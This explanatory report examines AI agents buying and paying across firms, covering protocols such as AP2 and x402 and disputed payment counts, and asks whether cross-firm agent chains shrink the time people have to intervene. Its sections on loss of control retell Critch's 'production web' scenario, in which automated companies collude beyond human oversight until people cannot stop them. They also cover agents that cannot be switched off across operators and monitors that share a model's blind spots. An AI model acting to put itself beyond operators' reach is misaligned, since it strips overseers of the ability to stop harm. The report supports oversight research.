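# Whether AI agents transacting across organizations shrink the window for intervention

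## Agents that buy, sell and negotiate for firms

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a software loop. The model plans a step toward a goal, the software carries it out through a tool (a web search, a database query, a payment) and returns the result, and the model plans the next step. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it has this loop. They call the software that runs the loop the harness. A firm can build a checkpoint into the harness so that a person must approve an action before the agent takes it.

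Firms first used agents for internal work and for answering customers. They have since begun to let agents deal with other firms by finding suppliers, agreeing on prices, placing orders and paying. The *principal* is the person or firm that an agent acts for and that its commitments bind. The *operator* is the organization that runs the agent and can switch it off. The two are often the same, but when a shopkeeper rents a purchasing agent from a software company, the shopkeeper is the principal and the software company is the operator. The *counterparty agent* is the agent on the other side of the deal, run by a different operator. Because neither operator can switch off both agents, some researchers and regulators fear that people will have less time to step in when a deal goes wrong.

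How much control a firm keeps depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: systems in which one organization governs every agent, shared environments in which several organizations accept common rules, and the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. A purchase between two firms falls into the second setting if both have joined a scheme with binding rules, and into the third if they have not.

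### One purchase, from search to delivery

A bakery chain's purchasing manager might tell the firm's agent to buy 2,000 cake boxes for at most $900 and have them delivered by Friday. No single standard covers the transaction between that agent and the box maker's sales agent. They rely on a patchwork of protocols, which are published rules for the form and order of messages. Most of these protocols are new. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) lists four major payment standards that appeared within a single year.

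The bakery's agent first uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to look up how many boxes are in stock. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP to connect models to tools and data. *AgentRFC* (2026), a security study of agent protocols, describes how a host application connects through MCP to servers that offer the model tools and documents. The agent's operator chooses the servers.

**Discovery.** The bakery's agent can find a seller's agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google developed and the Linux Foundation now hosts. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) dates its version 1.0.1 to May 2026. Under A2A, the box maker publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that lists what its agent can do and where to reach it. Similarly, under the 25 August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which UCP's *AP2 Mandates* follows, a business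 lists its capabilities in a file at a fixed address on its own website. In both cases, the seller controls what the file contains.

**Identification.** A2A makes signing Agent Cards optional, so a card may carry no proof of who wrote it. Payment card networks offer a stronger check, mainly of the buyer. Money.bg's *Visa и Mastercard изграждат платежна инфраструктура* reports that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, built with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, uses cryptographic signatures to tell genuine agents from malicious bots. Visa also keeps a directory of verified agents that merchants can consult.

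**Negotiation.** A2A carries the messages as a task that passes from "submitted" to "working" and ends as completed, failed or canceled. Canceling the task does not withdraw the agent's credentials, for which A2A has no rule. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol goes further and sorts messages into types such as propose, accept, reject and counter. Neither protocol specifies what an agent should offer or concede. Those choices depend on each side's model and on its principal's instructions, which the other side does not see. Suppose the agents settle on $860.

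**Authorization.** The box maker now needs proof that the bakery wanted this order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) exists for this step. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, and released version 0.2, which added purchases at which no person is present. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, rests on mandates, digitally signed records of what a principal allows. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and a Payment Mandate covers the money. (*A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) still uses the older names, Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.) With the manager away from the screen, the purchase runs as follows:

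1. The manager approves the limits in advance, and "open" mandates record them. The screen for this approval must run without a language model. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent, and the specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.
2. The box maker sends a signed checkout with the items and the price.
3. The bakery's agent signs "closed" mandates for exactly this checkout. A cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, ties them to it, so a later change of price would show.
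4. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the Payment Mandate against the manager's limits and only then releases a payment credential.
5. The box maker checks the Checkout Mandate in the same way and passes the payment to its processor.

A manager who is present approves the finished checkout directly, so the open mandates are not needed. Either way, the checks must run in deterministic code, because AP2 treats any party that communicates through a language model as a potential attacker. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis, points out that AP2 relies on A2A for messages and MCP for tools, so a weakness in either can spread into AP2 despite the mandates. Version 0.2 also does not cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another.

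The FIDO Alliance also received Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which deals with proof after a transaction. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes it as evidence that banks, networks and merchants can each check without relying on one company's logs.

**Payment.** For $860 a card will do, and the card network and the bakery's bank then handle the charge much as they would any other. Had the manager been shopping inside ChatGPT, the purchase could have gone through the Agentic Commerce Protocol of OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, which runs an agent's checkout over the merchant's existing payment system. (It shares the initials ACP with IBM's protocol and is otherwise unrelated.)

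Cards work badly for very small sums. Suppose the bakery's agent also buys a delivery-route estimate from a data service for two cents. A fixed card fee of about 30 cents would be far more than the price. The x402 protocol serves this kind of purchase. It is named after the status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's engineers set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes the sequence. The buyer's software requests a resource, and the server replies with the code and a price. The software then repeats the request with a signed payment authorization. An intermediary called the facilitator verifies the authorization and records the transfer on a blockchain. The money is almost always USDC, a stablecoin, which is a digital token whose issuer keeps its value at one dollar. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, Cloudflare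 and the crypto exchange Coinbase incubated x402, and the Linux Foundation now looks after it. Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo have a newer rival, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which also accepts cards.

Nobody reviews an x402 payment between the agent's signature and the transfer. Hodge notes that this leaves no point between the two for a confirmation step, a hold or a review queue. A firm that wants one has to add it before the agent signs, for instance in the harness.

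**Delivery.** The data service delivers by answering the request, though Airre and Lijour, in *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*, warn of a gap between the request and the confirmation of payment. The cake boxes travel by truck and can fail to arrive even after AP2 has given the bakery's agent signed receipts for the checkout and the payment. Those receipts record only that the seller and its processor accepted the mandates. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) divides a purchase into intent, authorization, payment and fulfillment, and observes that different parties may handle these stages at different times. Keeping the stages consistent is then a separate security problem.

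### How far deployment has come

The parts of the cake-box purchase all exist, but firms that run the whole chain are much harder to find. Lumar (2026), a vendor that tracks how ready websites are for agents, still listed AP2 among "early pilots" in late July and knew of no verified production use by a third party.

In mid-2026, the most common arrangement was also the most limited, with the agent recommending products and a person paying. In a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents this way. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Rabobank complete AI agent payment in Netherlands* describes the usual process, in which an assistant shows some products and the shopper then goes to an outside checkout to pay.

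Agents that buy from ordinary shops came next. OpenAI opened Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025 for purchases from Etsy and Shopify merchants, and by November Mastercard had enabled Agent Pay for all US card issuers, according to Money.bg. Visa moved from controlled tests to live purchases in Europe in July 2026. More than 30 card issuers took part in that launch, along with merchants such as lastminute.com and Frasers, according to The Paypers' *Visa expands agentic commerce access in Europe*. Each purchase requires the cardholder's explicit authorization and stays within limits the cardholder has set.

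By October, payment companies were speaking of a boom. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) quotes Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, who saw "a bit of a turning point" and credited mass-market personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Lambert has a commercial interest in this view, and only a month earlier *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) had found shoppers reluctant to let agents complete a purchase. Breeden's description is probably going out of date, but it is hard to say how fast. The card networks publish figures on the banks and merchants that can take part, but little on how many purchases agents make.

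AI agents have begun to handle trade between firms. The Paypers' *Visa and Lianlian complete first B2B agentic transaction* describes how an agent of the Chinese payments company Lianlian compared suppliers, ordered a product sample and paid for it, within spending limits set by the business. Nothing in the article suggests that the supplier also used an agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines is more ambitious. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reported in June that the service lets a business issue credentials to its agents and set what they may buy and how much they may pay. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a pilot in Singapore in which an agent used it to buy digital services.

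In much of what is called agent-to-agent payment, the seller is a simple server that answers every request with the same price, rather than an agent. So far, agents that bargain with each other for different firms are easier to find in experiments than in actual commerce.

### What the payment counts measure

The widely repeated claim that agents have made 176 million payments worth $73 million appears in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents as *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026). The entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports from late May 2026, and it carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's views. The monitor classifies it as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm. The press reports trace back to Harvey, *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report by the crypto firm Keyrock in collaboration with Coinbase, Tempo and Virtuals. Coinbase and Tempo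 build agent-payment systems and benefit when the reported figures are large.

Those two figures give an average payment of about 41 cents. Harvey puts the median much lower, between one and ten cents, and reports that 76% of payments are under 30 cents. Even if the smaller half of the payments were all ten cents and the next 26% were all 30 cents, they would total only about $22 million, so the largest quarter of the payments must have accounted for more than two thirds of the money.

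Other counts of x402 give quite different totals.

| Source | What it covers | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | x402, to spring 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Visa | x402 to 21 April 2026, without identified test and wash activity | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Hodge | x402 through known facilitators on three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

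Each average is the total value divided by the number of payments. Visa describes the average payment as "a fraction of a cent", which is inconsistent with its own totals. Hodge's count ends months after Harvey's and includes more payments but less money, so the two cannot be measuring quite the same thing.

The larger problem is that x402 does not require an agent. A scheduled script, a load test or a person moving money between two of their own accounts leaves the same kind of record. The facilitator usually pays the network fee, so users can inflate the transaction count cheaply. Hodge, who works for the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, tried to clean the data by removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This removed about half the value and left $25.62 million.

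He then asked how much of the remainder could have come from agents. A loose test counted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. A strict test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. On the loose test, 7.5% passed, or roughly $1.9 million over the whole period. On the strict test, 0.6% passed, or roughly $154,000. Hodge concedes that both figures could be too low, because an agent that keeps buying one service at one price would look like a script. But they would have to be far too low for the $73 million to be a sound measure of what agents spend.

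Chainalysis, another blockchain-analysis firm, has more encouraging figures. BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* reports that the firm counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, the busiest network for them. A Turkish report on the same figures, *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, adds that 89.3% of wallets first funded in the second quarter of 2026 received more money within 30 days, compared with 70.6% of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025. Chainalysis interprets this as use beyond one-off trials. But the comparison covers only wallets that paid on at least two separate days, which already excludes most one-off trials, and a wallet run by a script needs topping up as much as one run by an agent.

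These counts exclude card purchases, which make up most shopping on behalf of consumers. A blockchain record alone also cannot show whether the buyer and seller belong to different organizations or whether they negotiated. For anyone monitoring these payments, the pattern matters more than the total. Hodge points out that the payments fall below nearly every threshold for value and above nearly every threshold for number, so controls designed for human customers miss them on both measures.

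## The argument, and what the window for intervention is

Whether people can still step in when a deal between agents goes wrong depends on four lengths of time. The window for intervention opens when the fault occurs, even if nobody has noticed it yet.

- **D** is the time until someone notices the fault.
- **A** is the further time until someone understands it and finds a person entitled to act.
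- **S** is the further time until the stop reaches every agent involved.
- **H** is the time from the start of the fault until people can no longer undo the harm at acceptable cost.

The window for intervention is what remains of H after the other three:

window = H − (D + A + S)

A two-hour window means people could lose two hours anywhere along the way and still prevent lasting harm, while a negative window means the stop comes too late. The formula is this report's own analytic aid, and none of the researchers discussed below uses it.

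### One fault in one company, then in three

Suppose the bakery chain owns the factory that makes its cake boxes and the mill that makes the cardboard, and runs an agent at each. At 9 a.m. a software update causes the purchasing agent to read "2,000 boxes" as "2,000 packs of ten", so it orders 20,000 boxes. The factory's agent orders enough cardboard for them, and the mill's agent schedules a production run. At 3 p.m. the mill will cut the cardboard to a size that no other customer uses, so H is six hours.

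All three sites appear on one dashboard, and after an hour a planner notices that the cardboard order makes no sense. Tracing the error and reaching the operations manager takes 45 minutes. The manager has authority over all three sites, and within 15 minutes staff have paused the agents and withdrawn the orders, with four hours to spare.

Now suppose the bakery, the box factory and the mill are separate companies. The bakery's order looks like good business to the box factory, and the box factory's order looks like good business to the mill. Nobody notices a problem until noon, when the bakery's finance staff read the day's spending report. Their logs record only what their own agent ordered, so they phone the box factory, which phones the mill, and each company has to find someone with the authority to cancel a signed order. All this takes two and a half hours. The bakery can stop its own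 agent in a minute, but the other two agents keep working until their operators stop them, which takes another hour.

| | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| D, noticing | 1 h | 3 h |
| A, understanding and finding authority | 45 min | 2 h 30 min |
| S, stopping every agent | 15 min | 1 h |
| H, harm beyond repair | 6 h | 6 h |
| Window | 4 h | −30 min |

These numbers are invented, and different ones would give a different result. If the mill held unusually large orders until the next morning before cutting, H would rise to 24 hours and the three companies would have 17.5 hours to spare, even though nobody reacted faster.

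"Shrinking the window" can mean two things. The table compares agents inside one company with agents at three, and in that comparison the extra delay comes from noticing, understanding and stopping. One could instead compare agents with human clerks at the same three companies. Clerks might have taken two days to pass the order down to the mill, which would make H much longer. A clerk at the box maker might also have phoned to ask whether the bakery really wanted ten times its usual order, which would make D shorter.

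The formula simplifies in two ways. Harm usually becomes permanent gradually, so a late stop may still prevent part of the loss. The stages can also overlap. An operator who stops first and investigates afterwards saves most of A but loses business whenever the alarm is false.

### Five premises

The argument that trade between agents shrinks the window rests on five premises:

1. Agents at different firms react to each other, so a fault at one firm changes what agents at other firms do.
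2. No operator sees the whole chain of reactions.
3. No operator can stop the whole chain.
4. The chain runs faster than people can respond.
5. Its results are hard to reverse.

If agents at different firms did not react to each other, each fault would stay within one firm, and the operator there could deal with it alone. Poor visibility into the chain lengthens D and A, and lack of control lengthens A and S. Speed and irreversibility shorten H.

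All five premises are matters of degree, and one that holds weakly can offset one that holds strongly. A very fast chain leaves plenty of time to intervene if a bank can reverse its payments the next day. The premises therefore must all hold in the same dealings. Evidence of speed in one market and of irreversible transfers in another does not establish a short window in either.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody in the chain of companies behind even a single AI system has a complete picture. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the customer may never hear of those weaknesses. Firms keep such knowledge to themselves for commercial reasons, and some risks appear only when parts from several suppliers run together. The paper is about suppliers rather than trading partners, but a deal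 between three firms can involve three such chains.

### From the production web to official reports

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) presents the argument as a story about a "production web". Software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that do not automate fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin to trade with each other and with robotic factories, until together they need nothing from companies outside the web. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Consumers receive cheap goods and have no harm to sue over. By the time people are certain that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, people depend on the companies for basic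 needs and cannot stop them. The companies keep using up farmland, water and oxygen until humanity dies out.

Critch retold the story in different versions that all end the same way. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the stricter ones give way. Critch calls this kind of development a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues when someone interferes with one participant, and that it matters little who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, so correcting or shutting down one AI system or company may not be enough to stop it.

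Critch also wrote a faster version, the "flash economy", in which the traders are software organizations that bargain in ordinary language and settle in a digital currency. Five of these organizations exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Some officials worry, but the organizations seem beneficial, so governments are slower to act together than they would be in a pandemic.

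The stories illustrate a possibility but contain no data on how likely it is. A company whose software served its shareholders would have good reason to warn them long before the oxygen ran out. The stories work only if owners gradually stop checking their software, because each check makes them slower than their rivals, and if neither owners nor governments can agree on a limit. That is possible, but it is a strong assumption about competition. Machine speed plays only a modest part, except in the flash economy. In the other stories, people lose control over years because they recognize the harm late and have come to depend on what they would need to stop.

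Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, shifted the emphasis to accountability. They sort society-wide harms from AI by whose actions led to them, whether those people formed a unified group and whether they acted deliberately. The production web falls under "diffusion of responsibility", where no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology. They also describe a mechanism that applies directly to trade between agents. Automated companies close deals faster when they partner with other automated companies, so the slower firms, which still have people in the process, drop out of the chain. Stopping the web then becomes a collective action problem, because people must agree on when and how to do it, and even the best outcome brings decades of economic dislocation. Their one historical case, the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, turned out better because people intervened afterwards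 and reversed the damage.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, names three ways for interacting agents to fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) instead of telling a single story. It also lists seven conditions that make failure more likely. The report puts more weight on speed than Critch did. Competition pushes financial firms to use trading agents that act much faster than their overseers, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems with more fast-moving agents may be less stable in general.

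Hammond and colleagues also explain why a firm might deliberately give up its power to intervene. A promise is worth more to the other side if nobody can take it back, so a firm may delegate a decision to an agent because no person can then overrule it. The box maker might offer the bakery a discount on orders that its manager cannot cancel. The bakery could rely on the discount, but the box maker would lose time to correct a mistake. In a network, the commitments of a few agents could set off many others. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far studied unstable dynamics mainly in small, abstract games with simple learning programs, so this research is weak support for claims about procurement.

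*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, warns that a network of agents could become more capable than anyone realizes. Agents with different skills might together perform any task that a person can, although none of them could do so alone. In the paper's small example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, another analyzes the trend and a coordinating agent writes the financial report. A large network might gain the ability to do any human task without a clear moment when this happens. There may then be no obvious fault to notice, and D has no natural end. Tomašev and colleagues also doubt that anyone could oversee such a network centrally, because so many agents contribute to each result. They present all this as a hypothesis about future networks.

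The argument appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries. Reid and colleagues cite the report for the findings that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail and that interactions between agents add risks.

Reid and colleagues' version of the argument comes closest to the five premises. They count as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including a shared file. When several organizations put agents into a common environment, each loses what they call unilateral reach, and some failures lie beyond any single organization's controls. A failure can spread faster than a person can intervene, and it can overwhelm escalation procedures that assume human speed. The further a firm moves from systems it governs alone toward the open internet, the more it depends on others' controls. This version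 doesn't depend on a threat to humanity. Reid and colleagues write for firms deciding whether to deploy an agent, and they accept that a firm may tolerate more failures where little is at stake.

This literature also discusses a second window, the years left in which to make rules, whereas the formula above measures the hours or minutes left in one incident. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, in an essay for the peace research institute SIPRI, warn that the opportunity to ensure responsible use of agents may soon close, because adding safeguards to a technology already in wide use is expensive. Critch's slower stories are mostly about this second window too. The two windows are connected, since firms that adopt agents before agreeing on how to stop them will face a long S in every later incident. But a short time for making rules does not show that incidents will leave little time to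 respond, or vice versa.

### Switching off your own agent

One objection is that although no operator can stop the whole chain, nobody needs to, because every operator can switch off its own agent. If each one does so when something looks wrong, the chain stops even though nobody sees or controls all of it. Similarly, a shopkeeper who distrusts an order can refuse it without understanding the whole economy.

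The objection is right while a fault is confined to one agent and its deals are still open. If the bakery had stopped its agent at 9:01, before the order went out, there would have been no chain.

Switching off an agent accomplishes less once the agents have made agreements. A signed order still binds the bakery after its agent has stopped, and the box maker's agent keeps buying cardboard to fill it. Switching off the bakery's agent may even remove the quickest way to cancel the order.

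Leaving first can also be expensive. If the box maker turns off its sales agent because one order looks odd, it also turns away all its other customers, who may go to a competitor whose agent is still running. If the suspicion was correct, the mill and the bakery share the benefit without sharing the cost. Each company therefore has some reason to wait for another to act. This problem becomes extreme in the production web, because by then people cannot survive without the companies they want to stop.

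An operator also needs a reason to use the switch. In the procurement example, the bakery has one because it will have to pay for 18,000 boxes it does not want, but the box maker sees only a day of very high sales. The objection is therefore strong where a fault soon costs money to someone who can stop it, but weak where every firm in the chain appears to profit until the whole arrangement fails.

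### Slow adoption and approval steps

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology". They expect it to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, because organizations change slowly, and they think people can remain in control while it spreads. On that view, firms will keep approval steps for as long as agents make costly mistakes, and long chains of agents with no person in them will stay rare.

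Conditions in mid-2026 mostly fit this picture. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that organizations rarely deliberately connected their agents to one another's. Agents that dealt with outsiders mostly did narrow jobs like extracting data from documents or answering customers from a handbook. When one agent passed work to another, often only one was active at a time. The consultations covered a selection of firms and could have missed unusual ones, and Reid and colleagues think startups may be the first to find uses for highly autonomous agents.

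Approval steps can also prevent the problem. At the price in the earlier example, 20,000 boxes cost about $8,600. A rule that the manager must approve any order above $2,000 would have caught the mistake inside the bakery, and the length of the window would not have mattered.

It is less certain how long adoption will stay slow. According to US Census Bureau figures cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), AI use among companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% by August. Among all US businesses it stood at 22%. The rise among large companies is quick, but the figures cover AI use in general, and using AI to draft letters is very different from letting an agent sign contracts.

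Tomašev and colleagues expect the pace to depend on the cost of connecting agents. They agree that electricity and information technology needed long and expensive reorganization before they paid off. If connecting agents remains costly, networks will stay sparse. If common standards bring the cost close to zero, they think "hyper-adoption" is possible, in which the agent economy grows more complex faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. The new payment and messaging protocols are meant to lower that cost, but cautious firms may still choose not to use them.

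Approval steps may remain in place but stop working as a check. Reed and colleagues warn that people who review an AI system's suggestions can stop using their own judgment and approve whatever arrives. A manager who has approved hundreds of correct orders will probably read the next one less carefully. Reed and colleagues expect the firm to guard against this through training and internal procedures. Competition works against these safeguards if rivals without an approval step close deals sooner.

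There is also little public sign that large companies are preparing for trouble between agents. Saeri and colleagues searched documents from the 100 largest listed companies and found that only one acknowledged multi-agent risks. This is weak evidence that the others are unprepared, because a company can manage a risk without publishing anything about it, and many of these firms may have had no interacting agents.

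The normal-technology view gives good reason to expect few chains of agents across firms in the near future, and time to learn from small failures. It is less informative about how long the window for intervention is in a chain that already exists. If three firms have connected their agents and dropped their approval steps, other firms' caution doesn't give them any more time to intervene.

### Using software to watch the agents

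Software can monitor agents quickly enough to catch faults early. The nonprofit Partnership on AI recommends real-time failure detection, in which software tracks an agent's actions, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or alerts a person. If such a monitor had flagged the bakery's order after five minutes instead of three hours, the three companies would have had 2 hours and 25 minutes to spare rather than being half an hour late, even if the phone calls and the stop had taken just as long. Agents therefore do not have to shrink the window, and with good monitoring a firm might notice a fault sooner than it would have noticed a clerk's mistake.

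The improvement depends on which agents the monitor watches. One that watches only the mill's agent would register a valid order from a regular customer. According to the SIPRI essay, AI laboratories already use real-time monitors and automatic cutoffs, but these usually cover a single company's agents, and no framework requires or enables laboratories to test their agents with each other. Faster detection also does little to improve A when staff at three firms must still work out whose agent caused the problem and who may cancel what.

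Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that agents built on similar models can all make the same mistake at once. When every agent confidently gives the same answer, a person or a monitoring program can mistake this for healthy agreement. A monitor that relies on a similar language model might also accept the mistake. An ordinary program that limits the size of an order does not have this weakness, but it catches only the kinds of fault that somebody anticipated.

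False alarms limit how strict any monitor can be. If the box maker's monitor halts the sales agent at every unusual order, the box maker loses sales each time, while a fault the monitor misses may mainly hurt the bakery. The box maker therefore has a reason to set the threshold for halting too high.

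## How agents at different firms become coupled

The argument that the window for intervention is shrinking assumes that agents at different firms react to each other. *Coupling* is a link through which one agent's output changes what another agent does. A fault can reach several firms through direct messages, a shared environment, a common model or a shared supplier, but only some of these routes involve coupling.

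The bakery's mistaken order reached the mill through direct messages, with each agent reading an order and acting on it. Agents can also delegate work, as when the box maker's sales agent asks a haulage company's agent to arrange a truck. Misunderstandings are more likely when these messages are free-form text. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company's chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with an empty field for the departure airport would have made the booking agent ask. Agents also tend to assume somebody has approved a request that comes from another agent.

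Agents in a shared environment affect each other through something they all observe and change, such as a price or a stock level. Suppose two bakery chains buy from a wholesaler whose website shows how many boxes are left. One chain's agent orders 20,000 by mistake, and the count drops. The other chain's agent treats the drop as a sign of shortage and orders two months' supply early. The agents have exchanged no messages, and neither firm's log has any record of the other firm. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a similar scenario for an electricity grid, where trading agents herd and make prices swing.

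Agents that run on the same or similar models may react alike to the same input, which is called common-model correlation. If a supplier's notice says "minimum 50" without specifying boxes or packs, agents at a dozen firms may all guess packs. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, evaluated more than 350 models and found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

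Finally, firms may depend on the same supplier. If an identity service fails, the agents of every firm that uses it can't prove whom they act for, and sellers turn them all away. Sharing a supplier is different from sharing a model, since firms can run the same model on their own servers or different models in the same data center. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) treats a bad update or a corrupted software component as a "common shock" that hits a whole population of agents at once.

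### Two agents that never communicate

Suppose a bakery in Lyon and a bakery in Osaka use purchasing agents that run on the same model. The agents buy from different suppliers, watch different prices and never exchange messages. One morning both read "2,000 boxes" as "2,000 packs". One test for coupling is whether the Osaka agent would have acted differently if the Lyon agent had been off. It would not have, so the two agents are not coupled. Their mistakes are correlated because the shared model is a common cause. If two agents used the same supplier, an outage there would likewise change what both do without either affecting the other.

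In a chain of messages, stopping one agent early enough protects every firm further along. Stopping the Lyon agent does not protect the Osaka firm, because the two agents share a model rather than a chain of messages. However, if both firms rent the model from one company, that company can correct or suspend it for both. S, the time a stop takes to reach every agent, could then be shorter than in a chain of separate operators.

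The misread order is also easier to catch in testing, because a tester could find it with one agent and one order form. It is therefore not emergent behavior, which Darius and colleagues define as behavior of a whole system that arises from interaction and that nobody can deduce from the individual components. The rush for boxes at the wholesaler is harder to find by testing one agent, because each agent's purchase looks sensible on its own.

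Now suppose that both bakeries buy cardboard from the same mill. Their agents place oversized orders at the same time, cardboard runs short, and each agent responds to a shortage that the other helped to cause. The agents are coupled through the mill's stock, and because they run on the same model, they push it in the same direction at the same time. Correlation from a common model is therefore most dangerous among agents that also share an environment, as trading agents in a financial market do.

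### What an operator can see and stop

Reid and colleagues divide their settings into three tiers: singular (one governing organization), federated (common rules) and open (no central authority). What an operator can see and stop differs by tier.

| Tier | Basis of trust | What an operator can see | What an operator can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The agents' known origin | All its agents and their records | Every agent |
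| Federated | The common rules, or whoever runs the scheme | Its own agent, and what the rules make others disclose | Its own agent; others only through the scheme |
| Open | Verification, or none at all | Its own agent and the messages it receives | Its own agent; it can also refuse to deal with others |

A system's tier depends on whichever pair of interacting agents shares the least governance, so a single outside agent can move the system out of the first tier. For example, a shop might build a help desk for human customers and govern every agent in it. If a customer then sends a personal agent to the help desk, the shop is dealing with an agent it does not control and may not recognize as an agent.

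Even in the first tier, authority over every agent does not guarantee a clear view of what they have done. The history of a task may be scattered across several agents, with no single complete record. Reid and colleagues list this among the conditions that make failures more likely.

The tiers describe links between agents, so they capture common causes less well. A firm that rents its model from a vendor governs its agents but may not control the vendor's updates. Reid and colleagues treat the firm and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent, which keeps the system in the first tier. The firm can still stop all its agents after a bad update, but it cannot keep the same update from reaching its trading partners.

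### How far a fault spreads

For faults that pass from agent to agent, the key number is the *branching ratio* m, the average number of further agents to which one faulty agent passes its fault. Suppose the box maker's agent sends a wrong product code to four trading partners, and each partner's checks catch the error 80% of the time. On average the error gets through to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 agents. If each of those agents also has four new partners with equally good checks, m is 0.8 at every step. The expected total, including the first agent, is

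1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m) = 1/0.2 = 5

If the checks catch only 70% of errors, m rises to 1.2. The expected total is then about 225 agents after 20 steps, and it keeps growing without limit. (A price fall that feeds on itself follows the same formula, with the loop gain in place of m.)

In practice, a fault eventually runs out of new agents to reach. Some outbreaks die out by chance even when m is above one, and a single agent with hundreds of partners can do far more damage than expected from the average. The formula also leaves out time. With m at 1.2, an error reaches 225 agents in 20 steps, which gives staff 20 days to intervene if each step takes a day, but only 20 minutes if each takes a minute.

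Little is known about the value of m in trade between firms. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's measurements of a system in which one agent planned a task, a second carried it out and a third criticized the result. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors, so the 80% in the example may be optimistic where the only check is another language model. But those agents worked together on one task, and a trading partner that could lose money has more reason to install a strict check. Ordinary software can also reject an invalid product code every time.

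Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, derive a similar threshold for a fleet of agents. In their model, dividing the network into segments helps limit contagion, as does making the agents different enough that one attack does not work on all of them. But segments that block only technical connections can fail if a compromised agent can persuade other agents through ordinary messages. Their numbers are illustrative, so their work does not show where the threshold lies for real firms.

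### Errors that do not average out

Common-model correlation requires different mathematics, because nothing passes from one agent to the next. Suppose N agents each forecast next month's demand for cake boxes. The forecasts are right on average, but a single forecast typically misses by s = 100 boxes. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated and one if they are identical. The variance of the average forecast, meaning its mean squared error, is

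s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

With unrelated errors, the average of 100 forecasts typically misses by 10 boxes, because most of the errors cancel. With r at 0.5, it misses by about 71 boxes. The average of a million forecasts would still miss by about 71, because adding agents shrinks the term (1 − r)/N toward zero but leaves r·s² unchanged. That remaining variance equals the variance of an average over 1/r independent agents, or two agents when r is 0.5.

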